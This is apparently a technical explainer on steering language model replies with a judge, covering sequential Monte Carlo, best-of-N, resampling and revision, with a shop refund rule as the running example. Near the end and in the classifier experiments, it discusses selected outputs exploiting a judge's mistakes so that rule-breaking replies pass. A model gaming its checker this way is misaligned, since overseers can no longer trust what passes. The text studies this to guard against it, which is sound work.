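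Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* that a scorer can look accurate across many problems by recognising which problems are hard, which doesn't help a program choose between two continuations of the same text. They therefore trained a small add-on to the generator's weights, partly on pairs of steps that followed the same prefix. Leaving out those pairs lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. The shop can apply the same idea without training anything, by writing several next sentences for each of a few dozen openings and checking whether its judge ranks each set correctly.

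### When to go back, and where to try harder

Xiong and colleagues' method generates one step at a time and rewrites a step only if the add-on rejects it. It allows up to eight attempts per step and 12 rejections per answer. If all eight attempts fail, it keeps the highest-scoring one.

This saves work because most steps are fine. In one case, they sampled 27 possible next steps after the same prefix and had the generator complete the answer 16 times from each. Half of the steps led to a correct answer in at least 94% of attempts, and only two did so in half of attempts or fewer. Writing several versions of every step would mostly replace one good step with another.

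Over five sets of competition problems, the trained add-on raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 54.5% to 64.6%, while the number of generated tokens rose by only 21%. Rejecting steps at random left accuracy at 54.5%, and an existing method with a separate scorer reached 56.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, the add-on raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.8%, and random rejection raised it to 60.3%. The comparison with random rejection is needed because some of the gain from a search can come from resampling alone.

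The training labels also matter when an accepted passage contains an error. For each solution, the researchers estimated the chance of success after every step and labelled as bad only the first step at which that chance fell clearly below a set fraction of its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled because those might have scored low only because of the earlier error. When they labelled all the later low-scoring steps as bad too, accuracy fell to 57.1% and the method used a third more tokens. A shop would have the same problem if its judge read the whole reply after each sentence. If the judge missed a promise when it first appeared but caught it later, it would reject every later sentence, however harmless, and no new version could pass. The program has to find the sentence that made the promise and restart from just before it.

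Accuracy was similar with passages of up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and lower with shorter or longer ones. These are long stretches of reasoning, so these lengths don't carry over to a reply of a hundred tokens.

A program can also write more versions at some points than at others. Quamar and colleagues, who score blocks of text with trained reward models, compared schedules with the same total budget. For example, one schedule might write six, three, two and one versions of four successive blocks, while another writes three of each. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote harmless answers using beam search, and GPT-4.1 compared each steered answer with an ordinary one. GPT-4.1 chose the steered answer 82.2% of the time when most of the budget went to the early blocks, 78.5% when it was spread equally and 75.3% when most went to the late blocks.

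Their explanation is that openings differ most in reward score. The variance of the scores fell by nearly half from the first block to the second, so trying more openings gives the program more to choose from. This may also help because the opening of an answer to a harmful question largely determines whether the model refuses or complies.

Quamar and colleagues expect the best schedule to depend on the task, and the refund rule may well need a different one. A reply can open with a harmless apology and not promise a refund until the fourth sentence. The shop could check where promises usually occur in past violations and have the generator write its extra versions there.

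## Sampling with judge scores as weights

Search methods look for the text with the highest score. A program can instead use the judge's scores as weights and draw a reply at random, so that each reply turns up in proportion to the generator's probability for it times its judge score. The target is the conditional distribution from Bayes' rule, with the judge score $s(x, y)$ in place of the unknown probability of compliance:

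$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average judge score of the generator's unsteered replies. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

### Why sample at all?

In the earlier toy case with three replies, a search would always return the same compliant reply, while a sampler would still promise a refund 3% of the time. With only three replies, the search looks like the better option for the shop.

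Picking the highest-scoring reply looks worse with a realistic number of replies, because the single highest-scoring text is often odd. Lew and colleagues give the example of continuing "The Fed says" with LLaMA 7B. A search that keeps many prefixes returns "no", although the model would write that only about once in 125,000 attempts. Any particular long continuation is even less probable, because the probability is spread over so many variants. In the shop example, the equivalent might be "Sorry.", which makes no promises but is no help either. A sampler returns such a reply only about as often as the generator writes it.

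Sampling is also less sensitive to small differences between scores. If two equally probable drafts score 0.95 and 0.96, a sampler returns them almost equally often, while a search always returns the one that scored 0.96.

### Extend, reweight, resample

Sampling exactly from $\pi$ would mean scoring every possible reply. *Sequential Monte Carlo* approximates it with a population of partial texts, called *particles*, each of which has a *weight*. A *potential* is a function that gives any text, finished or not, a score of zero or more. In judge-based steering, the potential is the judge score. The program starts with $N$ empty particles of equal weight and repeats three steps:

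1. **Extend.** The generator adds a randomly sampled token or sentence to each unfinished particle.
2. **Reweight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by its new judge score divided by its old one.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become too uneven, the program draws $N$ particles from the population, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. This *resampling* tends to copy promising particles and drop poor ones. All the weights then become equal again.

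When every particle has ended, the program draws one in proportion to the final weights.

The usual measure of unevenness is the *effective sample size*:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of particles, $N$, when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that by default resamples when the effective sample size drops below $N/2$.

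Suppose four particles all begin with "I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken." They start with the same score, so after the first extension their weights are proportional to their new scores.

| First extension | Score | Weight | Second extension | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The returns team | 0.9 | 0.45 | The returns team will | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| We will | 0.6 | 0.30 | We will refund | 0.05 | 0.04 |
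| You should get | 0.3 | 0.15 | You should get your | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Your money | 0.2 | 0.10 | Your money will | 0.05 | 0.04 |

After the first extension, the effective sample size is about 3.1, so the program continues without resampling. "We will" then becomes "We will refund", and its weight changes from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.6, or 0.025. Dividing by the new total of 0.6 gives the 0.04 in the table. The effective sample size is now about 1.7, below half of four, so the program resamples. On average, it makes three copies of "The returns team will". "You should get your", which might continue with "replacement", survives about half the time. The copies then diverge because the generator samples a separate continuation for each.

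Too many copies leave the population with little variety. Lew and colleagues reduce this problem by extending each particle in several ways and then cutting the enlarged population back to $N$ without drawing any particle twice. They also store the generator's intermediate computations for openings that particles share, so it doesn't process the same words again.

The program can draw tokens from a distribution $q$ other than the generator's own, called the *proposal*, if the weights correct for the difference:

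$$w_t = w_{t-1} \cdot \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{s(x, y_{\le t})}{s(x, y_{<t})}$$

For example, $q$ could be the same model with an extra instruction not to promise refunds. The closer the proposal is to the target, the less the weights have to correct. Lew and colleagues tested this by asking for a sentence that was probable after two different prompts. Drawing tokens according to both prompts worked better than drawing them according to one and weighting by the other.

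### Why only the final score sets the target

Over a whole reply, the updates multiply together and the intermediate scores cancel. Leaving out $x$, and writing $T$ for the number of steps,

$$\frac{s(y_{\le 1})}{s(\varnothing)} \cdot \frac{s(y_{\le 2})}{s(y_{\le 1})} \cdots \frac{s(y)}{s(y_{\le T-1})} = \frac{s(y)}{s(\varnothing)}$$

The denominator $s(\varnothing)$ is the same for every reply, so only the final score distinguishes them. Resampling resets the weights but doesn't change the target, because a particle's expected number of copies makes up for the weight it loses.

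When a judge misreads fragments in token-by-token steering, its wrong prefix scores permanently change the distribution that the program samples from. In sequential Monte Carlo, the score of the finished text sets the target, so prefix scores affect only how many particles the program needs, as long as they are positive. McCurdy and colleagues note that the weights vary least when the prefix scores equal the prefix value.

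The cancellation also holds if the program raises every score to the power λ, and the target becomes $p(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)^{\lambda}$. But the program must store each score and reuse it as the next denominator. If it scores the same prefix again and an inconsistent judge returns 0.7 instead of 0.6, the two terms no longer cancel.

Some methods omit the division on purpose. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a target that multiplies the scores of all the prefixes. This works when each score covers only the newest step, but if the judge reads the whole reply each time, the target would count the constraint repeatedly, as described earlier.

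### A score of zero

A particle with a score of zero has zero weight, so resampling never copies it. Its weight can't recover, since the next update would divide by zero. Loula et al. and McCurdy et al. therefore allow a zero only if every completion of the prefix would also score zero, which is the condition for a check to be sound for rejection.

A prompted judge that returns only true or false gives no such guarantee. If it mistakes "I can't promise a refund" for a promise, the program records a zero and drops every reply that begins with those words. Adding more particles won't bring those replies back if the judge repeats its mistake.

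The shop could replace zeros with a small number such as 0.01. This preserves the theoretical guarantee, but it may not help much with a small population. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted particles score 0.9 and keep that score to the end, while the tenth scores 0.01 now but would finish at 0.95. The tenth should supply about 10% of the replies, but it survives the next resampling only about 1.2% of the time. Even though its weight grows by a factor of 95 when it survives, it supplies only about 1% of the replies on average.

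The judge's probability of "Yes" is less likely to be exactly zero than a yes-or-no verdict, but an overconfident judge may still give 0.0001 to a prefix that could lead to an acceptable reply. For example, "We will refund" could get such a score if the prompt isn't about the finished reply, even though the text might continue with "your postage if the returns team approves".

### What more particles can achieve

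The main guarantee, stated by Lew and colleagues, is that under mild assumptions the distribution of the returned text approaches the target as the number of particles grows. But the judge defines that target, so adding particles doesn't correct the judge's errors on finished text.

Suppose 70% of the generator's replies comply, and the judge scores each reply 1 or 0, wrongly rejecting 10% of the replies that comply and wrongly accepting 20% of those that don't. It then accepts 69% of all replies, made up of 63% that comply and 6% that don't. About 6 / 69, or 8.7%, of the steered replies will still promise a refund, however many particles the program uses.

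The guarantee also doesn't establish how many particles are enough. Loula and colleagues point out that if the program only weights finished drafts, a method called *importance sampling*, the number needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the proposal and the target. Resampling is meant to reduce that number by abandoning bad drafts early.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for sequential Monte Carlo with imperfect prefix scores:

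$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2} + 1)}{N}}$$

The error is the largest difference between any event's probability under the program's distribution and its probability under the target. $H$ is the number of steps, $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise the prefix value, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the prefix scores are from the true values. The theorem assumes that the score of the finished text is correct.

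Even with perfect prefix scores and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, 5,000 particles are enough to keep the error below 0.1 for a reply of five sentences, and two million are enough for a reply of 100 tokens scored one at a time. Real tasks may need far fewer. But Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect prefix values, the standard algorithm can still need a number of particles proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Sampling each token in proportion to its probability times its prefix value would need only one particle in that case.

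They trace this inefficiency to how particles compete when the program normalises their weights. Their alternative accepts each extension separately with a probability proportional to its new score divided by its old one. This is exact for a single particle if the scores are perfect. With imperfect scores, this method needs more particles for longer texts, as does any other method that chooses survivors without looking ahead.

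### Experiments with programs as the check

Lew and colleagues introduced sequential Monte Carlo steering of large language models in a 2023 workshop paper that gave demonstrations instead of benchmark results. The tasks included limiting words to five letters, filling gaps in a template and satisfying two prompts at once. They used a program to check word length and the generator's own probabilities for the other scores, without a prompted judge.

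When a decoder only blocked tokens that would make a word longer than five letters, LLaMA wrote "mortg" and then couldn't finish the word. Sequential Monte Carlo conditions on the limit instead, so it can drop particles that reach such a dead end and continue from others.

Loula and colleagues then tested the method on four tasks, using ten particles. The generator was Llama 3 70B for the Python task and a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the other three. Every check was a program. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how drug-like the result is for the molecule task and accuracy for the others.

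| Task | What the program checked in partial text | Generator alone | Weighting finished drafts | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal planning goals | Whether a simulated plan reached the goal | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Python for data science | Whether the code ran on a test case | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Database queries | Whether columns belonged to the right tables | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
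| Molecules | Whether the structure was still valid | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

All tasks except Python also used a grammar to block invalid tokens. In planning, the grammar and resampling scored 0.40 without the simulation, so the simulation added little. For molecules, the same combination scored only 0.21 without the validity check.

In three of the tasks, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as weighting finished drafts, with a tenth of the particles. But running part of a program on a test case gives firmer evidence than reading part of a sentence. Loula and colleagues mention that another language model's criticism could serve as a score, but they didn't test this.

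### Programs written by a planning model

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write these checks. GPT-4o read the task and wrote a program that specified how to extend and score the text, and Llama 3.2 1B generated the text under the program's control. If the program crashed, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again.

The tasks included writing sentences with an exact number of characters or with certain words in certain positions, writing paragraphs with similar requirements, and solving puzzles such as planning a trip or writing a shopping list within a budget. The table shows the share of outputs that met the requirements and the coherence of the sentences on a ten-point scale.

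| Writer and method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles | Coherence of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompt only | 4% | 60% | 8% | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, checking finished drafts | 11% | 79% | 25% | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, steered without resampling | 87% | 80% | 38% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 88% | 42% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 24% | 87% | 25% | 9.1 |
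| o1, prompt only | 95% | 99% | 82% | 7.7 |

Most of the gain on sentences came from the programs' control over each step, since steering without resampling did slightly better than sequential Monte Carlo. Resampling made the text somewhat more coherent, but still much less coherent than unsteered text. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to judge coherence only to evaluate the text, not to steer it, though the programs could in principle have called a judge for their scores.

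Resampling did harm on one task, which required sentences to include given words, and the share of valid sentences fell once there were more than eight particles. The program resampled after every word, using weights from a prompt that didn't mention the required words. A particle that had just added one of them looked improbable, so resampling tended to remove it. Grand and colleagues suggest extending each particle until it contains a required word, and only then comparing it with the others. A shop could have the same problem if its judge gave low scores whenever "refund" appeared, before the sentence had made clear that the shop was declining one. Resampling only at the end of the sentence would avoid this.

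McCurdy and colleagues applied the approach to language teaching. A small model had to write a tutor's next turn using a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". A fast text search scored each prefix, for instance by looking for "enjoy", and a grammatical parser checked the finished turn. People wrote the checks for the first five constructions.

With a detailed prompt and these checks, raising the number of particles from one to eight increased the success rate of Qwen 2 0.5B from 58% to 98%. Generating eight complete turns and rejecting those that failed the parser gave a success rate of 82%. In earlier work, Llama 3.3 70B, which is 140 times larger, had reached 96% with prompting and an additional validation step. GPT-5-nano checked for the construction, but only in completed text. In a small sample, human raters found the construction in 35% of Qwen's turns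 with one particle and 98.5% with 16.

The program can combine constraints by multiplying their scores. When the tutor also had to stick to words that advanced beginners know, the program succeeded 85% of the time with four particles, compared with 95% without the vocabulary limit. With eight particles, the rate rose to 94%.

In a harder test, Llama 3.1 8B had to use between one and six constructions in one turn, and GPT-5.4 wrote the checks. Average success rose from 49% with one particle to 72% with eight and 78% with 32. FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier for each construction, reached 69%. The researchers revised eight of the 29 generated checks by hand after poor early results, so the comparison isn't purely between automatic methods.

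GPT-5.4 then wrote usable checks for 1,218 of the 1,222 constructions in a reference list. Llama, steered with 16 particles, succeeded on 88.7% of the easiest group and 74.6% of the hardest. GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% and 95.8% on the same groups when it wrote the turns itself, without steering. Steering was therefore mainly useful for bringing a small, inexpensive model closer to the performance of a strong model that is only prompted.

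### Results with trained scorers

Golowich and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on mathematics problems, using a small Qwen2.5 generator and a trained process reward model with 7 billion parameters. They compared 32 particles with 32 independent solutions and, in both cases, returned the one with the highest final score. On most problems, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate.

Golowich and colleagues also varied how extreme the reward model's scores were. On ten problems, settings that took the prefix scores further from the correct distribution often produced more correct answers. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more thoroughly but also remove some correct ones. That loss hardly matters to a user who needs only one correct answer. Similarly, the shop needs one good reply, not a faithful sample of all the good ones.

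Markovic-Voronov and colleagues scored text with process reward models for mathematics and unit tests for code. After resampling, their method rewrites the last block of duplicated particles with low scores, then generates short continuations of the old and new versions to help decide which to keep. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding this step to sequential Monte Carlo with the same scorers raised accuracy from 71.0% to 79.0% on mathematics and from 78.7% to 87.8% on code.

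They also report large gains over best-of-N, but their best-of-N chose the solution with the highest generator probability, without using the scorers. The comparison therefore can't show whether sequential Monte Carlo is better than scoring finished drafts.

Ahmed and colleagues aim to sample from the same conditional distribution without a population of particles, using the token-level method described earlier. Their checks were trained classifiers for toxicity, sentiment and topic. Llama 3.2 1B wrote ten continuations for each of 400 prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 37.3% of prompts without steering, 2.8% with best-of-N and 0.3% with their method. Perplexity was 12.2 without steering, 15.5 with best-of-N and 14.9 with their method.

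In the sentiment test, the new method raised the average score for positive film reviews from 57 without steering to 93 out of 100. It is unclear how far the method exceeds best-of-N, because the paper's text and table give different best-of-N figures for the average score of the least positive of ten reviews. One gives 70.8 and the other 15.2, compared with 84.5 for the new method.

In all three tests, the classifier that steered the text also measured success, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its mistakes.

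### Using a prompted judge

None of these experiments used a prompted judge to steer the text, so they don't measure how well sequential Monte Carlo would enforce the refund rule. A judge can replace the program in the algorithm with no change to the formulas, but it is slower and makes different mistakes. Loula and colleagues report that their checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because the programs ran their slow computations only at the end of a statement or clause.

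The shop should likewise call its judge only at the end of each sentence. With ten particles and five sentences per reply, that takes 50 judgements, whereas calling the judge after every token of a 100-token reply would take 1,000. Writing ten complete drafts requires about as much generation as running ten particles, but only ten judgements.

As with token-level steering, the additional judgements are worth making only when compliant drafts are rare. If one draft in a thousand complies, ten independent drafts will include a compliant one only about 1% of the time, and a judge that scores promising openings higher could raise that chance substantially.

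## Selecting and revising finished drafts

When a fair share of drafts already meet the requirements, the program can wait for a finished reply before calling the judge. It can then generate new drafts until one passes (*resampling*), pick the best of a fixed number of drafts (best-of-N), or have the generator revise a draft using the judge's written feedback.

Because the judge reads only complete replies, the shop can word its rule as it would for a person, and the error rates it measured on finished replies apply directly. However, if a draft breaks the rule early, the text generated after that point is wasted. Resampling and best-of-N also discard the good sentences in a bad draft, while revision can keep them.

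### What share of accepted drafts comply?

Let $\theta$ again be the share of drafts that comply. The judge passes a share $1 - \text{FRR}$ of those and a share FAR of the others, so the share of accepted drafts that comply is

$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\theta\,(1 - \text{FRR})}{\theta\,(1 - \text{FRR}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{FAR}}$$

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the accuracy of resampling. The denominator is the chance that a draft passes, so the expected number of drafts is one divided by the denominator.

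Suppose the judge passes 95% of drafts that comply with the requirements and 30% of drafts that don't. If 60 of 100 drafts comply, the judge passes on average 57 of those and 12 of the other 40, so 83% of accepted drafts comply. If only 10 of 100 comply, it passes on average 9.5 of those and 27 of the other 90, so 26% of accepted drafts comply. The program needs about 1.4 drafts per accepted reply in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

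Passing the judge multiplies a draft's odds of compliance by $(1 - \text{FRR})/\text{FAR}$, here 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Halving the false rejection rate would hardly change that factor, but halving the false acceptance rate would double it, raising the two shares from 83% to 90% and from 26% to 41%.

### Trying again

It is tempting to think that a judge with these error rates would do better if the program could try more often. But the generator writes each draft from the same prompt, without seeing the earlier ones, so a rejection carries no information about the next draft. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that with up to $N$ independent drafts, the chance of ending up with a correct accepted one is

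$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{accepted}) \times \big(1 - (1 - p)^N\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single draft passes. Only the second factor depends on $N$. For the case in which 10% of drafts comply:

| Drafts allowed | Chance that one passes | Chance of a compliant accepted reply | Share of accepted replies that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 21.8% | 26% |
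| 16 | 99.9% | 26.0% | 26% |

This holds for a single message, but across many messages, retrying lowers the share of accepted drafts that comply. Suppose half of the customers write simple messages, for which 60% of drafts comply, and half write angry ones, for which 10% do. Of the drafts accepted at the first attempt, 63% comply. Most simple messages get a reply early, so later attempts go mainly to the angry ones, and only 36% of the drafts accepted at the fourth attempt comply. With one attempt, the program sends a compliant reply to 33% of customers and promises a refund to about 20%. If it retries until a draft is accepted, those figures rise to 54% and 46%.

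*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found a higher share of wrong answers for problems that had needed more attempts. Language model judges underestimated that share.

A program should therefore stop after a few attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 solutions to each of a set of programming problems and accepted the first that passed the problem's tests. A correct solution earned 1 point, and a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit on attempts was often below ten when wrong solutions were penalized, and for weak models it could be zero.

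If a promised refund costs the shop four times what a good reply is worth, sending an accepted draft is worthwhile only when more than 80% of such drafts comply. For simple messages, 83% do. For angry messages, only 26% do, so those messages should go to a colleague without any automatic reply. A better generator would also help. With this judge, a generator whose first drafts comply 30% of the time does better than the 10% generator, no matter how many drafts the 10% generator writes.

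A second check can raise the share if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent checks each have the error rates above and a draft must pass both, the shares rise from 83% to 94% and from 26% to 53%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that stopping at the first rejection saves calls without changing which drafts pass. In the harder case, this takes an average of 1.4 checks per draft instead of two.

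A second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and a majority vote can even do harm. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, with each verdict coming from one of eight language model judges chosen at random. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Passing therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.79, down from 1.84. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting reinforces errors that most judges share. On difficult science questions, the vote accepted more right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones, and with 64 drafts it raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

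### Keeping the best of several drafts

Best-of-N doesn't need a passing score, but it returns a draft even when every draft breaks the rule. If 10% of drafts comply, all four drafts in a set will break the rule 66% of the time, and even a perfect judge can only pick the least bad one. The shop should combine the methods by first rejecting drafts that break the rule, then ranking the rest on tone and helpfulness.

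Dorner and colleagues prove, under weak assumptions, that resampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of drafts. Resampling stops as soon as a draft scores high enough, while best-of-N writes all N even when the first is excellent. With unlimited computation, both reach the same accuracy, which depends on how many of the very highest-scoring drafts are correct. A small trial can't reveal that limit, because with few drafts the results depend mostly on whether the judge gives low scores to the clearly bad ones. Two judges may therefore give the same results with four drafts and very different ones with a hundred. However, best-of-N allows the program to write all the drafts at once, and the amount of computation is known in advance.

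The passing mark should also depend on how many drafts the program can generate. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, a check with a mark of 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt, because it rejected correct repairs and there was no other draft to use instead. Iyengar's planning method used no check with one attempt, a lenient mark with two, and a stricter mark with four or more.

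Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-N with the same generators, judges and questions as in their beam search. The selected answer beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of two generators, two judges, two subjects and four values of N. The average gain rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with 4 drafts to 17.2 with 40. The drafts' average score stayed close to that of a single answer, so the gain came from the judge's choices.

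A separate model again graded the results, but the judge had the grading checklist and the generator didn't, so part of the gain comes from that extra information. The shop would give its rule to the generator too, so it should expect a smaller improvement.

Picking the best of many can also be harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) asked judges to find one verified piece of work by a research agent among four to seven flawed alternatives. Their scores were less reliable on this task than in single comparisons.

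### Revising from feedback

In Zhang and colleagues' revision test, the judge read the answer and the checklist and chose one to three broad faults from a list of eight, such as unsupported claims or an unanswered part of the question. In a second call, it turned these faults into concrete feedback without seeing the checklist, which kept the checklist's contents from reaching the generator. The generator then rewrote its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B's feedback helped more than GPT-OSS-20B's in every comparison.

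These gains are relative to the first draft, so some of the improvement might come from a second attempt alone. Other evidence suggests a second attempt without feedback achieves little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten items, and let them revise up to four times. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every item.

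| Model | First answer | After four revisions without feedback | After one revision with the failed items | After four revisions with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |

The gains are large partly because the feedback could reveal parts of the answer. For most problems, the researchers had derived the checklist from a reference answer, so a failed item could show what that answer contained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist without being told which items it had failed, it reached 70.7% after one revision, not far below the 76.4% in the table. GPT-4.1 supplied both the feedback and the final grades, so the last column measures how well the responses met GPT-4.1's grading standards.

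A generator that already has the shop's rule gains less from such feedback, but may still need violations pointed out. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trained a model to draft, review and revise its own text under constraints such as forbidden words. The model missed most violations but often corrected the ones it found.

Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used programs to list every remaining violation of rules about length, required words and forbidden words. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Llama also did much better than other small models when they all started from the same drafts, so its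 advantage came from revising.

Depending on the type of rule, 79% to 90% of failed attempts returned word for word to an earlier draft, and attempts that had repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation made two models that were stuck on length rules far more likely to write something new, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 percentage points. A program can easily detect a repeated draft, and it would then be better to hand the case to a colleague than to pay for more revisions.

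### Editing one constraint at a time

*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) splits an instruction into separate constraints, has a critic identify the ones the response breaks, and asks for a new response until the critic finds none or the attempts run out. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that rewriting the full response often broke constraints that the earlier version had met. Park's method also judges each constraint separately, but edits only the parts that fail. It first sends back drafts with structural faults such as repeated phrases, and it uses a program to count characters.

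In a comparison of overall quality, a language model preferred Park's revised responses to the originals 64% of the time. But when Park applied the method to 30,000 instructions, the final version scored higher than the first draft in only 11,686 cases, or 39%, by the method's own evaluation. A program should therefore replace the first draft only if the revision scores higher.

*ConWriter* (2026), a system for writing long stories, gives the reviser a more complete repair order. It lists the violated constraints, the evidence, the content to preserve and the changes to avoid. The system then rewrites selected sentences and checks the result again. For the shop, such an order might read:

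- Violated: the reply must not promise a refund.
- Evidence: "You'll have your money back by Friday."
- Preserve: the apology and the instructions for sending photos.
- Avoid: any new deadline or offer.

Unlike independent retries, revision can raise the share of accepted drafts that comply, because it changes $\theta$. If 10% of first drafts comply but 60% of revised ones do, 83% of accepted revisions comply, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because a generator told which sentence the judge flagged may reword the promise instead of removing it.

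The evidence on whether to revise or start afresh comes mainly from mathematics. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found independent attempts more accurate than asking a model to answer again or to look for its own mistakes. *ReAPO* (2026) used a checker to signal when an attempt had failed. Independent attempts were slightly better with a very small budget, but with a large one, they needed about 1.7 times as many responses to reach the same success rate as retries that could build on the failed attempt.

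### Counting the cost

The methods differ greatly in how much the judge has to read. The counts below assume a reply of 300 tokens in 15 sentences of equal length, and a 200-token judge prompt containing the rule and the customer's message. The token-level method builds a single reply and scores ten candidates per token. The passage-level method scores four versions of each sentence. For resampling, the counts assume that 60% of drafts comply and that the judge has the error rates used above. For revision, the judge reads both the first draft and the new one.

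| Method | Tokens the generator writes | Judge calls | Tokens the judge reads | Tokens read with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 300 | 3,000 | 1,050,000 | 18,200 |
| Sentence by sentence | 1,200 | 60 | 21,600 | 1,700 |
| Best of four drafts | 1,200 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Resampling until one passes | 435 | 1.4 | 720 | 640 |
| One revision | 600 | 2 | 1,000 | 800 |

Without caching, the judge processes the prompt and the whole prefix again at every call, so token-level steering requires about 500 times as much processing as best-of-four. Caching stores the judge's intermediate computations for text it has already processed, so each call has to process only the new text and the end of the prompt, here five tokens such as "Answer:". Token-level steering then requires 13 times as much processing as best-of-four, and judging by sentence requires almost as little as judging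 whole drafts.

The saving depends on putting the rule and the customer's message before the reply in the prompt, because a cache is only valid up to the first token that changes. If a 60-token question came after the reply, as in the template of Schick and colleagues, the judge would have to process the question again at every call, and the token-level count would rise from 18,200 to about 183,000.

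Even with caching, the token-level program has to pause for the judge 300 times and the sentence-level program 15 times, while best-of-four can send all its drafts to the judge at once. Caching also doesn't help with text that the judge writes. A 100-token explanation for each verdict would add 300,000 tokens to token-level steering, 6,000 to sentence-level steering and 400 to best-of-four. So a judge that reasons at length is mainly practical for whole drafts, and even there it may not be the best use of a compute budget. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that, under realistic compute budgets, trained scorers that return only a number are more efficient than judges that write out their reasoning.

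A judge with a tenth of the parameters does roughly a tenth of the computation per token. Reading 18,200 tokens with it would therefore take about as much computation as reading 1,800 with the larger judge, slightly more than the larger judge needs for best-of-four. But if the smaller judge's false acceptance rate were 40% instead of 30%, the share of accepted drafts that comply would fall from 83% to 78%.

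The shop can also have the small judge reject obvious failures, so that the large judge scores only the remaining drafts. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which of several cheap judges to use for each response, while keeping false acceptances and false rejections below chosen limits. The method needs correct labels for some responses, which the shop's staff would have to provide.

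The number of drafts can understate how much compute retrying takes. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every task it tested, and that questions with low pass rates produced longer answers. The messages that need the most drafts may therefore also need the most tokens per draft. When Iyengar's program stopped at the first accepted solution to a programming problem, it used 5% to 25% less compute with roughly the same success rate. Using the saved compute on problems that had no accepted solution yet raised success by about half a percentage point.

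## What happens when text is selected to please the judge

The shop measures its judge's error rates on ordinary drafts, but a program that sends only the highest-scoring draft may send one that the judge overrates.

Suppose 5% of drafts promise a refund in words that the judge misreads, and the judge scores these drafts above every compliant one. Best-of-N returns a compliant draft only if none of the N drafts is of this kind, so it returns a promise with probability $1 - 0.95^N$:

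| Drafts (N) | Chance that the winning draft promises a refund |
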